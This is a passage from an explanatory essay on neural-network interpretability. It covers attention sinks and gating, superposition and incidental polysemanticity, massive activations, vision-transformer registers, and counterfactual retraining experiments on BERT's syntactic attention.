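Larger heads gave the model more weights, and perplexity improved from 11.3 to 10.1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of head size. But sinks also became more common with larger heads when the total head dimension stayed fixed. The sink ratio was 11 percent with 512 heads of dimension 8 and 52 percent with 16 heads of dimension 256.

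Runs that trained better tended to have more sinks. With a quarter of the standard learning rate, the sink ratio was 18.6 percent and the perplexity 11.8. Training on twice as much text improved the perplexity and raised the sink ratio to 63.3 percent. Sun and colleagues call the sink ratio a proxy for how healthy the optimization is. One exception was a run whose learning rate stayed at its peak, which had a higher sink ratio (56.8 percent) than the standard run but a worse perplexity (10.7). Their experiments with gates show that the relationship holds only while the architecture stays the same.

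### Gates

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a head's output, so a head with a gate near 0 writes almost nothing wherever its attention goes. Sun and colleagues compared gates that depend on different things:

| What the gate depends on | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Current hidden state, one gate per output coordinate | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Current hidden state, one gate per head | 6.4% | 10.1 |
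| Current hidden state, one gate per token for all heads | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| Nothing (a fixed gate for each head) | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| The token's position | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| The token's initial vector | 31.1% | 10.0 |

A fixed gate can turn a head down permanently, but the apostrophe head has to be off for most tokens and on for a few. Nearly all the sinks disappeared only when the gates could switch individual heads on and off in response to the context. This is good evidence that sinks perform this switching in ordinary models.

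Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found the same in larger training runs at Alibaba. Adding a gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. In a model with 15 billion weights, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token, the gate improved perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Adding a similar or larger number of weights in other ways improved it only to between 5.95 and 5.98. The gated models also did better on texts longer than those in training, by more than 10 points on one benchmark. These improvements may not come from the loss of the sinks, because the gate also adds a nonlinear step between two matrices that would otherwise act as one.

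Removing sinks by replacing softmax itself has been less successful at scale. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) reports that Softpick, an attention rule that needs no sink, nearly matches softmax in small models but falls behind in larger ones. Softpick's inventors attribute this to attention heads that stop learning.

### Which kind of requirement?

Predicting text does not require sinks, because gated models do it at least as well without them. In an architecture that uses softmax without a gate, a head does need a sink if it must write nothing for some tokens while using the content of others. This does not settle how many heads of a language model must do that. Sun and colleagues trained a model with ordinary softmax and a loss only on long contexts, and its low sink ratio did not worsen its perplexity. Training therefore influences how many sinks form, as do the random seed and, in Gu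 and colleagues' runs, the strength of weight decay.

Even so, sinks are not simply spandrels of softmax. A dome on rounded arches has spandrels from the start, but a transformer develops sinks only during training. Softmax requires each head's attention weights to sum to one, and evenly spread weights would satisfy that rule. Training instead concentrates the weight on one token and shrinks that token's value vector. The benefit seems to lie in writing nothing, because heads with a built-in slot returned to the first token when the slot began to add something to the output. Sinks are therefore closer to an adaptation under a constraint than to a by-product of the optimizer. Ran-Milo's theorem holds for any optimizer, whereas the outlier coordinates that Adam produces in small models nearly vanish when SGD replaces Adam.

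## When does a neuron respond to unrelated features by chance?

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, and only 5,203 of the descriptions captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. Some of the remaining neurons may be hard to describe for reasons other than polysemanticity, but polysemanticity is clearly common.

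The usual explanation is adaptive. Features share neurons because there are too many features for each to have its own, and sharing lowers the loss.

### Sharing for lack of room

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a dog in a picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term superposition for when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with m neurons has at most m directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature has to overlap with others. This overlap causes interference, in which the readout for one feature picks up part of another that is active.

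Interference matters less when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Suppose a single number h has to carry two features, x and y, neither of which is ever negative. The network can store h = x − y, then read x back as ReLU(h) and y as ReLU(−h). If x is 0.8 and y is 0, both readouts are right. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.6, h is 0.2 and the readouts are 0.2 and 0. The alternative is to store x alone and always guess the average for y. If each feature is independently active with probability p, and takes a random value between 0 and 1 when active, the expected squared errors are

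$$\text{sharing: } \frac{p^2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{dropping } y\text{: } \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

| How often each feature is active | Error from sharing | Error from dropping y |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Half the time | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 5 percent of the time | 0.0008 | 0.016 |

Sharing does better whenever p is below 4/7, because it goes wrong only when both features are active at once.

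Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in small trained networks that compressed features into fewer numbers and reconstructed them with a ReLU. One network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs like x and y above. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. In networks with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important joined them as features were absent more often. A network without the ReLU kept only the five most important features, however often features were absent.

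Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived an exact condition for a network that predicts a weighted sum of squared features. They measured the share of a dimension that feature i receives as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where W_i is the feature's direction. This capacity is 1 for a feature with a direction to itself and ½ for each feature in an opposite pair, and the capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. Features more important than some cut-off λ, which depends on how many dimensions are available, get a whole dimension. Those less important than 2λ/(k − 1) get nothing, where k is the kurtosis of the features, and those in between share. At a kurtosis of 3 or less there is no range in between, so sharing never pays. A feature that is zero 95 percent of the time and normally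 distributed otherwise has a kurtosis of 60, which makes the top of the sharing range about 30 times the bottom.

Superposition is therefore adaptive structure under a constraint, much like attention sinks.

### Sharing without a shortage

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. Their research report *Incidental polysemanticity* analyzes the process in an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with n features and m ≥ n hidden neurons.

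Each feature i has a list of m starting weights W_i, one per neuron, drawn at random. Each training input contains exactly one feature. The loss for that feature has three parts:

$$(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |W_{ik}|$$

The first part rewards reproducing the feature at full strength, and the second penalises interference with other features. The third is an L1 penalty of strength λ (no relation to the cut-off above), which favours having few active neurons. Leaving out interference and a constant factor, the size of each nonzero weight changes at the rate

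$$(1 - \|W_i\|^2)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda$$

The upward push on a weight is proportional to its size, but the downward push is the same for every weight. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink.

Suppose a feature has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on three neurons and λ is 0.1. The threshold is 0.43, so the smallest weight shrinks while the other two grow. Their growth brings ‖W_i‖² closer to 1, which raises the threshold. By the time the smallest weight reaches zero, the others are roughly 0.83 and 0.41 and the threshold is near 0.7, so the second weight is shrinking too. Eventually only the first weight is left, at about 0.95. The neuron that starts with the largest weight usually ends up as the only one representing the feature.

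Suppose the same neuron has the largest starting weight for both dogs and aeroplanes. If both weights are positive, a picture of a dog also produces some "aeroplane" in the output. This interference pushes both weights down, and the neuron stops representing one or both features. If one weight is positive and the other negative, the product W_i·W_j is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero. There is then no error, and the neuron continues to represent both features, which the report calls a benign collision.

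Training does not undo a benign collision, even if hundreds of other neurons are idle. To move to an idle neuron, the aeroplane feature would need a weight there to grow from zero. But a weight of zero gets no upward push, and the L1 penalty pushes any tiny weight back down. Chance determines which features share a neuron, and training then maintains the arrangement, as it does with the coordinates that carry massive activations.

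### How many collisions to expect

If each of n features picks one of m neurons at random, any two features pick the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

If 100 features each land on one of 1,000 neurons at random, they form 4,950 pairs, and on average about 5 of those pairs (4,950/1,000) share a neuron. The chance that all 100 features land on different neurons is below 1 percent, even though at least 900 neurons have no feature.

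The report gives the same formula, then halves it because only collisions between weights of opposite sign survive. This predicts about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons, or 2.5 in this example. The group tested the formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, where it predicts 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest size and 4 at the largest. The measured counts followed this trend, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate.

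The main weakness of the experiment is that no two features appeared together. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes co-occurred, because dogs and aeroplanes would then cancel each other out on the shared neuron. The group replied that most unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice, but agreed that the effect needed measuring. The reply is plausible for very sparse features, since sharing a neuron adds only a tiny error for them in the earlier calculation, but the toy model doesn't show how often two features can co-occur and still share a neuron.

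Few large networks use an L1 penalty on their activations, which is another reason for caution. Lecomte and colleagues report that neural noise (random disturbances to neurons' activity) can also produce incidental polysemanticity.

Starting conditions matter in other toy models too. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes networks whose neurons started with a negative bias, which kept them mostly inactive at first. Without any L1 penalty, these networks reached a lower loss than the best L1-trained network, with about as little mixing of features. In the same paper, a weak L1 penalty left more polysemantic neurons than a strong one. An L1 penalty can have this effect and also the seemingly opposite one in the collision result. It concentrates each feature on a few neurons, which removes diffuse mixing, but it then holds in place any two features that have concentrated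 on the same neuron.

Learning speed is another cause, separate from crowding and chance. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained a ReLU network to list an object's properties in three contexts. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. Each context-specific module the network learned was active in two contexts, rather than one, and produced outputs for all three. Other modules cancelled the resulting errors. Jarvis and colleagues showed that this arrangement reduces the loss fastest, and that the bias toward reuse grows with the number of contexts and layers.

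### Telling the explanations apart

| Test | If features share for lack of room | If features collided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Add neurons | Sharing should end once there are about as many neurons as features | Sharing should fall only in proportion to 1/m, and persist until m is near n² |
| Change the seed | Amount of sharing stays similar, and related statistics favour some pairings | Amount stays similar, but the pairings are random |
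| Change the L1 penalty or noise | Sharing should remain while features outnumber neurons | Collisions should change or disappear |
| Count recoverable features | More than the number of neurons | No more than the number of neurons |

In a toy model, adding neurons distinguishes superposition from chance most clearly. With 100 features, 100 neurons make superposition unnecessary, but it takes about 10,000 to reduce the expected number of feature pairs that share a neuron by chance to one half. In a language model, the number of features is unknown, and a wider network may use its extra neurons for rarer features that it had previously ignored. Sharing that persists after widening is therefore compatible with both superposition and chance.

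Comparing networks trained from different seeds gives limited evidence about whether features share a neuron by chance. Elhage and colleagues considered detecting polysemantic neurons by looking for groupings that differ between models, but found that the statistics of the data strongly affect which features share. For example, features that never occur together tend to end up in opposite directions. A pairing that recurs across seeds is therefore poor evidence for chance, but one that varies may still come from crowding, since equally sparse and important features are interchangeable. The reuse that Jarvis and colleagues describe should also recur across seeds, because it comes from the data and the speed of learning.

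The most direct test for superposition is to count features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calls features superposed only if their directions overlap and a decoder can recover each one to a stated accuracy. A neuron's response to several features guarantees neither condition. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and "noun" points along (0.6, 0.8) and "plural" along (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, but the layer has no superposition, because it has only two features and their directions are at right angles.

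In a trained network the features are unknown, and the methods for estimating them can invent features or merge separate ones. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) concludes that sparse autoencoders themselves produce latents that mix features when those features often occur together. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random, untrained one-layer networks make every pairwise combination of sparse on-off features readable. Finding far more readable features than neurons therefore does not show that training put them there or that the network uses them.

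### What trained models show

Llama 2 7B has to distinguish 32,000 output tokens using a vector of 4,096 coordinates. If each token counts as a feature, features outnumber dimensions about eight to one. Shi and colleagues describe a prediction by Liu and colleagues that overlap between the tokens' directions should make the loss fall in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows. The fit to open language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1. This supports superposition at the output but provides little evidence about the neurons inside the network.

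A network with fewer neurons than features doesn't always share neurons between features, either. The survey describes a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. An early study found that it beat a baseline that served only 50 of the features, apparently by sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the features in the task, and it vanished when they removed the mixing. On the corrected task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that sharing depended on the loss function. A network trained on squared error served half the features and dropped the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which makes a few large errors much more costly than many small ones, each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

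Some neurons appear polysemantic because researchers count one feature as several. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) points out that a neuron active for both "river bank" and "savings bank" may simply detect the word "bank". The paper compares neuron activity for pairs of sentences in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion weights, using 407 words with several meanings. In every model, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activity than different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs sharing a word and 0.076 for pairs sharing a meaning. For neurons that a standard measure flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form.

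That 57 percent applies only to words with several meanings. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the measure for GPT-2, they reclassified between 6.5 and 10.4 percent of the flagged neurons, an estimate they consider conservative. In GPT-2, a sparse autoencoder with 128,000 latents blended word senses about as often as one with 32,000.

Measures of overlap also need a null model. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30 percent of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for positive film reviews and the 30 percent most active for negative ones, and found that the two sets shared more than 60 percent of their neurons. Two random sets of that size would share 30 percent on average. But both kinds of review are English prose about films, so much of the excess could come from neurons that respond to what the reviews have in common.

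The evidence that Lecomte and colleagues' mechanism can make neurons polysemantic is stronger than the evidence that it does so in language models. Shi and colleagues conclude that polysemantic responses alone don't show what caused the mixing, and nobody knows what share of the polysemantic neurons in a large model arose by chance.

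## Can incidental structure become necessary later?

Two features that share a neuron by chance can keep sharing it for the rest of training. Other chance structures become useful later, because every weight update starts from the network's existing structure. In biology, Gould and Vrba called a trait that gains a new use an exaptation, and constructive neutral evolution explains how a protein can come to depend on another that once gave it no benefit. In neural networks, the most studied candidate for a chance structure that became useful is the massive activation.

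Later layers could come to rely on massive activations because a small weight change has more effect when the weight multiplies a large coordinate. In the earlier example of a token with two coordinates of 1,000, normalization turned the large ones into about 45 and the others into about 0.045. Raising a weight by 0.01 then raises the weighted sum by 0.45 if the weight multiplies a large coordinate, and by a thousandth of that if it multiplies an ordinary one. Adam changes weights by similar amounts whatever the size of their gradients, so a layer can learn to produce a constant fastest by using a large coordinate.

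### Zeroing the values and averaging them

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, tested whether trained models depend on these massive values. (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who later retrained 7-billion-weight models with altered normalization, are a different team.) In Llama 2 7B, the largest value averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values at each layer, and at most four of them are massive.

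The researchers changed those few values at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. Setting the values to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests from 69 to 37 percent, about the level of random guessing. Setting each value to its average over many texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69 percent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. The model therefore needs the massive values, but not their small variations from text to text.

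Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on 18 models. Replacing the massive activations with their average was harmless in every model that had them, but the effect of setting them to zero varied widely. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | about 26 million |
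| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

A model that assigned equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000, so the damaged Mistral did far worse than uniform guessing. In GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, zeroing changed perplexity by less than 1 percent. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. Models whose massive activations rise abruptly in the first layers and fall abruptly in the last ones tended to degrade more, but Gemma 7B collapsed without showing that pattern.

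Zeroing also exaggerates how much a model needs the constant. In the example with two coordinates of 1,000, setting both to zero cuts the root mean square from about 22 to about 1, so normalization makes every other coordinate 22 times larger. The next layer received nearly the same vector for that kind of token throughout training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. A collapse shows that the massive activations are load-bearing, meaning that removing them from the finished model does damage, but it is poor evidence of how much they help the model predict text.

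### Training with an explicit bias

Sun, Chen and colleagues suspected that the models were using massive activations as a bias, a learned number that a layer adds whatever its input. They therefore trained a version of GPT-2 in which every attention head had a bias of its own, in the form of an extra key and value that belonged to no token. The head's output becomes

$$\sum_i a_i v_i + a' v', \qquad a' = \frac{e^{s'}}{e^{s'} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

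where v′ is the extra value vector, s′ is the score that the current token gives the extra key, and the ordinary weights $a_i$ have the same larger denominator. They also trained a standard GPT-2 and one with a learned sink token at the start of every text. After about two billion tokens, all three had the same score on held-out text (3.04). Massive activations formed in the standard model and in the one with the sink token, but not in the one with explicit biases. There, most of the attention went to the extra slot, even in the first layers.

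Three other ways of adding a bias failed to prevent massive activations. One fixed the extra key and value at zero, so the score s′ is always zero and e^{s′} is 1. This gives the modified softmax that Kaul and colleagues combined with a new optimizer to remove outliers. Adding a learned constant to the head's output also failed.

The collapse occurred in Llama 2, but the retraining used GPT-2, which Owen and colleagues found could lose its massive activations without harm. The two experiments together therefore don't show that a trained model needs massive activations while the task does not. When the same team repeated the retraining in GPT-2, the explicit bias again shrank the massive activations, although the model scored lower on a test of common sense throughout training. In a Llama-style model with a billion weights, the explicit bias did not shrink them, and the largest value was 1,512,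 compared with 1,416 in the standard model.

Other changes did reduce massive activations in Llama-style models. When Owen and colleagues combined the explicit bias with a method that rescales the weights during training, the largest activation fell to 158, and average accuracy on a set of benchmarks was 52.0 percent, compared with 50.3 for the standard model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues later reduced the largest activation to 92 in a 7-billion-weight model by changing the normalization, without worsening perplexity. Yet setting massive activations to zero ruins the released Llama models of similar size. So trained models of this design depend on massive activations, even though predicting text does not require them. The evidence for these two claims comes from different training runs.

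### Constants that the model computes for itself

Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters. Unlike the weights, which are stored and stay fixed after training, a massive activation has to be computed for each text, but its value comes out almost the same every time. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of the tokens that carry massive activations point in different directions before the block that creates the large values, and in almost exactly the same direction after it. Their keys then occupy only one or two dimensions, which makes it easy for a head to learn to pick them out. Setting the values to their averages replaces the computed implicit parameter with a fixed one.

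An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, dispute the idea that the constant serves as a bias. They trained five versions of GPT-2, and outliers still formed in the version with a fixed bias and in the one with a bias whose strength depended on the context. Only two versions formed no outliers. One had Sun, Chen and colleagues' extra key and value, and the other multiplied the head's whole output by a learned factor that depended on the context. Both changes let a head reduce how much it takes from the other tokens. An and colleagues conclude that outliers serve to adjust the strength of attention.

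This is compatible with the averaging experiments, because the vector at the massive token can be constant while a head's attention to it changes with the text. The gated models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues also fit this account. Adding a context-dependent gate to each head removed most of the attention sinks and cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 186.

An and colleagues' scaling factor increased the number of weights by less than 0.1 percent and gave slightly better perplexity than standard GPT-2 (26.95 versus 27.24). It helped most when they deleted the smaller half of the weights, which raised perplexity to 39 in the model with the scaling factor and to 7,236 in the standard one.

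### Register tokens in vision models

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a token. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that some tokens in plain background areas had unusually large vectors, and proposed that the network was repurposing them for internal computation. According to *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which reassesses the original claims, these tokens were thought to hold little information about their own patch and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues added blank tokens, called registers, to the input and retrained. The large vectors disappeared from the patches, and the models did better at tasks that require a prediction for every part of the image.

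Sun, Chen and colleagues doubted that registers collect information about the image. They replaced every register's vector, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 training images. In four sizes of model, ImageNet classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the largest model stayed at 87.0 percent. So the models seem to use registers as constants when classifying, much as Llama uses its massive activations. They didn't test the tasks on which registers helped most. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) imitates registers without retraining the model, by finding the neurons that create the large vectors and editing their activity.

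The background tokens are a fairly clear case of exaptation. The engineer supplies a token to represent each patch before training starts, and some of these tokens acquire a different role during training. The same is true of the first token of a text. The large values are a harder case, since they form during training and may have been useful from the start.

### Neurons that matter only at the beginning

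Structure can also lose its use, as the eyes of blind cave fish did. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class of picture. They measured this with the index

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for goldfish and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Earlier researchers had found that deleting such neurons from a trained network often did little damage, which made it puzzling that they existed.

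Ranadive and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 90 passes through the ImageNet photographs. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. It stayed high in the last part of the network, but in the early and middle parts it fell within about five passes and settled at a lower level. Deleting the most selective neurons in those parts did more damage in the first few passes than later, but never as much as deleting random neurons.

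Ranadive and colleagues then added a penalty on selectivity to the loss, for the early and middle layers only. Networks with the penalty from the start had clearly lower accuracy throughout training. Networks that received it after the first pass through the data or later did almost as well as ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that the selective neurons in a finished network are vestiges of a brief period in which training needed them. They suggest that later layers can use crude class signals from earlier ones as a shortcut because an untrained network is almost linear, but they didn't test this directly.

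Two of their own results make "needed" look too strong. When they removed the penalty after the first few passes, the network slowly recovered over more than 20 further passes. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four passes also made the network much worse. They suggest that a network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity by itself. Another possibility is that any strong extra term in the loss does harm while the weights are still close to random. The timing of the rise and fall is well established for this one network and dataset, but the benefit of early selectivity is less certain.

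### Which came first?

For massive activations to be an exaptation, they have to appear before the network uses them. Many descriptions of trained models assume this order. Sun, Chen and colleagues write that models repurpose certain tokens to store biases, but their evidence comes from models that were already trained. Shi and colleagues report that attention sinks appear in the layers after the one where the massive activation arises, but the order of layers doesn't establish the order of training, and both could have formed at the same time.

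Checkpoints, the copies of a model that researchers save during training, show when the values form. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) finds that they are absent at the start and often peak early, then decline. When McClendon and colleagues set the weights that write to the largest coordinate to zero and resumed training, the value grew back, so training maintains it much as purifying selection maintains a gene. They did not test whether attention was already using the values, so it remains unknown whether that use came later. Fahradyan and colleagues, who had seen massive activations and resistance to adversarial changes rise together, also zeroed the six largest values in a finished Pythia model with 160 million weights. Its accuracy fell from 41 to 21 percent, but only to 40.6 percent when they zeroed six random values. This result also shows that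 the finished model uses the values, but not when that use began.

GPT-2, OPT and Phi-2 have massive activations but perform almost as well without them, which is the best hint that massive activations can exist before anything depends on them. But these are separate, fully trained models, and none is known to be an earlier stage of a model like Llama. The experiments with gates and scaling factors suggest the opposite. If massive activations shrink whenever attention heads have another way to reduce their output, the need to reduce it may have helped produce them. Because training updates every weight at every step, a small by-product and its use could also grow together, with neither coming first.

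The roughly 150 checkpoints released for each Pythia model are enough to test this. A researcher could remove the massive activations at each checkpoint while keeping the normalization divisor at its original value, so that normalization does not enlarge the other coordinates. If the activations were an exaptation, removing them should do little harm at some early checkpoints where they are already large. If they were useful from the beginning, the harm should grow as they do.

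## What can retraining show about whether a structure is required?

Naomi Saphra has urged researchers to think like evolutionary biologists. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she uses the title phrase for the habit of studying a network only after its training has finished. She compares many explanations of finished models to just-so stories, folk tales that give an animal's trait a purpose without asking how it arose. For centuries, Europeans believed that a cuckoo's egg honoured the bird whose nest it appeared in, and that the bird fed the chick out of hospitality. The story fits what an observer sees at the nest, and it fails only when someone asks how birds that lay in other species' nests evolved, as Darwin did in 1859.

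In Saphra's view, a structure that looks purposeful may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training. It may also have mattered mainly because something else later developed from it, as complex eyes evolved from simple light sensing. A finished model is enough to establish that a neuron responds to some property, so she doesn't claim that every question needs a training history. Establishing a cause takes an intervention, not just observation of the training run. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most interpretability research still treats the trained model as static.

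### Grading the evidence

In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra sorts evidence into observational, correlational and causal. Researchers can gather each kind from finished systems or from their development. Her example is the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each female. European scientists first guessed, from looking at the eggs alone, that the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed instead that they help a prinia tell its own eggs from those that cuckoo finches lay in its nest.

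Several kinds of evidence now support Swynnerton's hypothesis. The correlational evidence is that the cuckoo finch's favourite hosts have eggs with more individual markings than those of other nesting birds. Nesting birds also have more elaborate eggs on continents where this parasitism has a longer history. Saphra treats this as an observation of development, comparing each continent to a training checkpoint. The causal evidence comes from host species that spread to islands without parasites and lost their intricate egg markings over later generations.

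### Syntactic attention in BERT

Saphra's group applied the same grading to BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammar. When the model has to predict "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". Clark and colleagues described these heads in 2019. The same year, Voita and colleagues found that deleting such heads from a trained model did more damage than deleting others.

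Saphra argues that the deletions don't show that BERT handles grammar with these heads, because the heads could be a by-product. Even if the heads lost their use early in training, other parts of the network may have adapted to their output, for instance by cancelling it, and would then malfunction without it.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, started with 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed. (This is a different team from Chen, Lin and Yao, who studied gradient sinks.) They measured how often each model's best attention heads linked a word to its true grammatical partner, and how well the model judged grammar. The grammar test has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher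 probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

Among models trained from different seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar, and their loss was no lower. This could mean that the heads are irrelevant, or that syntactic attention varies too little between seeds for a difference in grammar to show up.

Next, the team trained three BERT models and measured them throughout training. Syntactic attention jumped at about 20,000 steps, while the loss fell steeply. Grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. This order suggests that the models' grammar depended on syntactic attention, though both could have depended on something else that changed at the same time.

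To test for a cause, they added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The sum covers every pair of words that parsing software had marked as grammatically linked in the training text. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight that any head gives from the first word to the second, plus the largest in the other direction. If these weights are 0.7 and 0.2, γ is 0.9. A positive λ therefore penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The team set λ to 0.001 to suppress the structure for part of training. At that value, 300 pairs with a γ of 0.9 would add 0.27 to a prediction loss of about 1.8.

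| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

With the penalty applied throughout training, neither syntactic attention nor grammatical ability ever spiked. This is much better evidence that the heads matter than the deletions were, because the network could have learned another way to judge grammar during training and did not learn one that worked as well.

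The other two treatments complicate the result. Rewarding syntactic attention made the loss much worse without clearly improving grammar, so a researcher who had run only that experiment might have called the structure harmful. Penalizing it for the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, and a researcher who stopped there might have recommended suppressing the heads early in training. By 300,000 steps the advantage had gone. The team had also chosen 3,000 steps because that setting had the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, and choosing a setting this way tends to exaggerate the gap.

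Chen and colleagues suggest that brief suppression helps because syntactic attention competes with another strategy. With the penalty on, the loss began to fall sharply at about step 6,000, long before the usual drop. The model improved first at predictions that relied on long stretches of text, so it had probably learned to use distant words. When the team lifted the penalty well before step 6,000, syntactic attention formed sooner and more strongly than usual. Lifting it while the model was changing strategy produced the worst models, and after a long suppression syntactic attention never spiked.

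### Designing a retraining test

Counterfactual retraining means training a model again with one factor changed, to see whether a structure still forms and whether performance suffers without it. The choice of factor determines what the test can show.

Retraining a model with a new random seed can show which of its properties depended on chance. In McClendon and colleagues' comparison of Pythia runs, massive activations formed with every seed but in different coordinates. Comparing seeds can also reveal a link between structure and behaviour if both vary enough across runs. Saphra said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that her group had found such links by comparing many runs.

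Retraining with a different optimizer shows what the search procedure contributed. Elhage and colleagues had concluded that Adam was the likely cause of outlier coordinates after ruling out other candidates. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then replaced Adam with SGD, and the outliers did not form.

Changing the architecture shows whether a structure is needed for the task or only for a particular design, as in the runs with altered normalization or explicit biases. Researchers can also vary the training data. Qin and colleagues changed its grammatical complexity and found that this determined whether models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts (described in *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

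The researcher should hold everything else equal, including the starting weights, the order of the data and the effort spent on tuning. Biderman and colleagues point out that what the researcher holds fixed changes the question. Someone who wants to know which training examples caused a behaviour can reshuffle the data and retrain to learn about training runs in general, or keep the original order to learn about one particular model.

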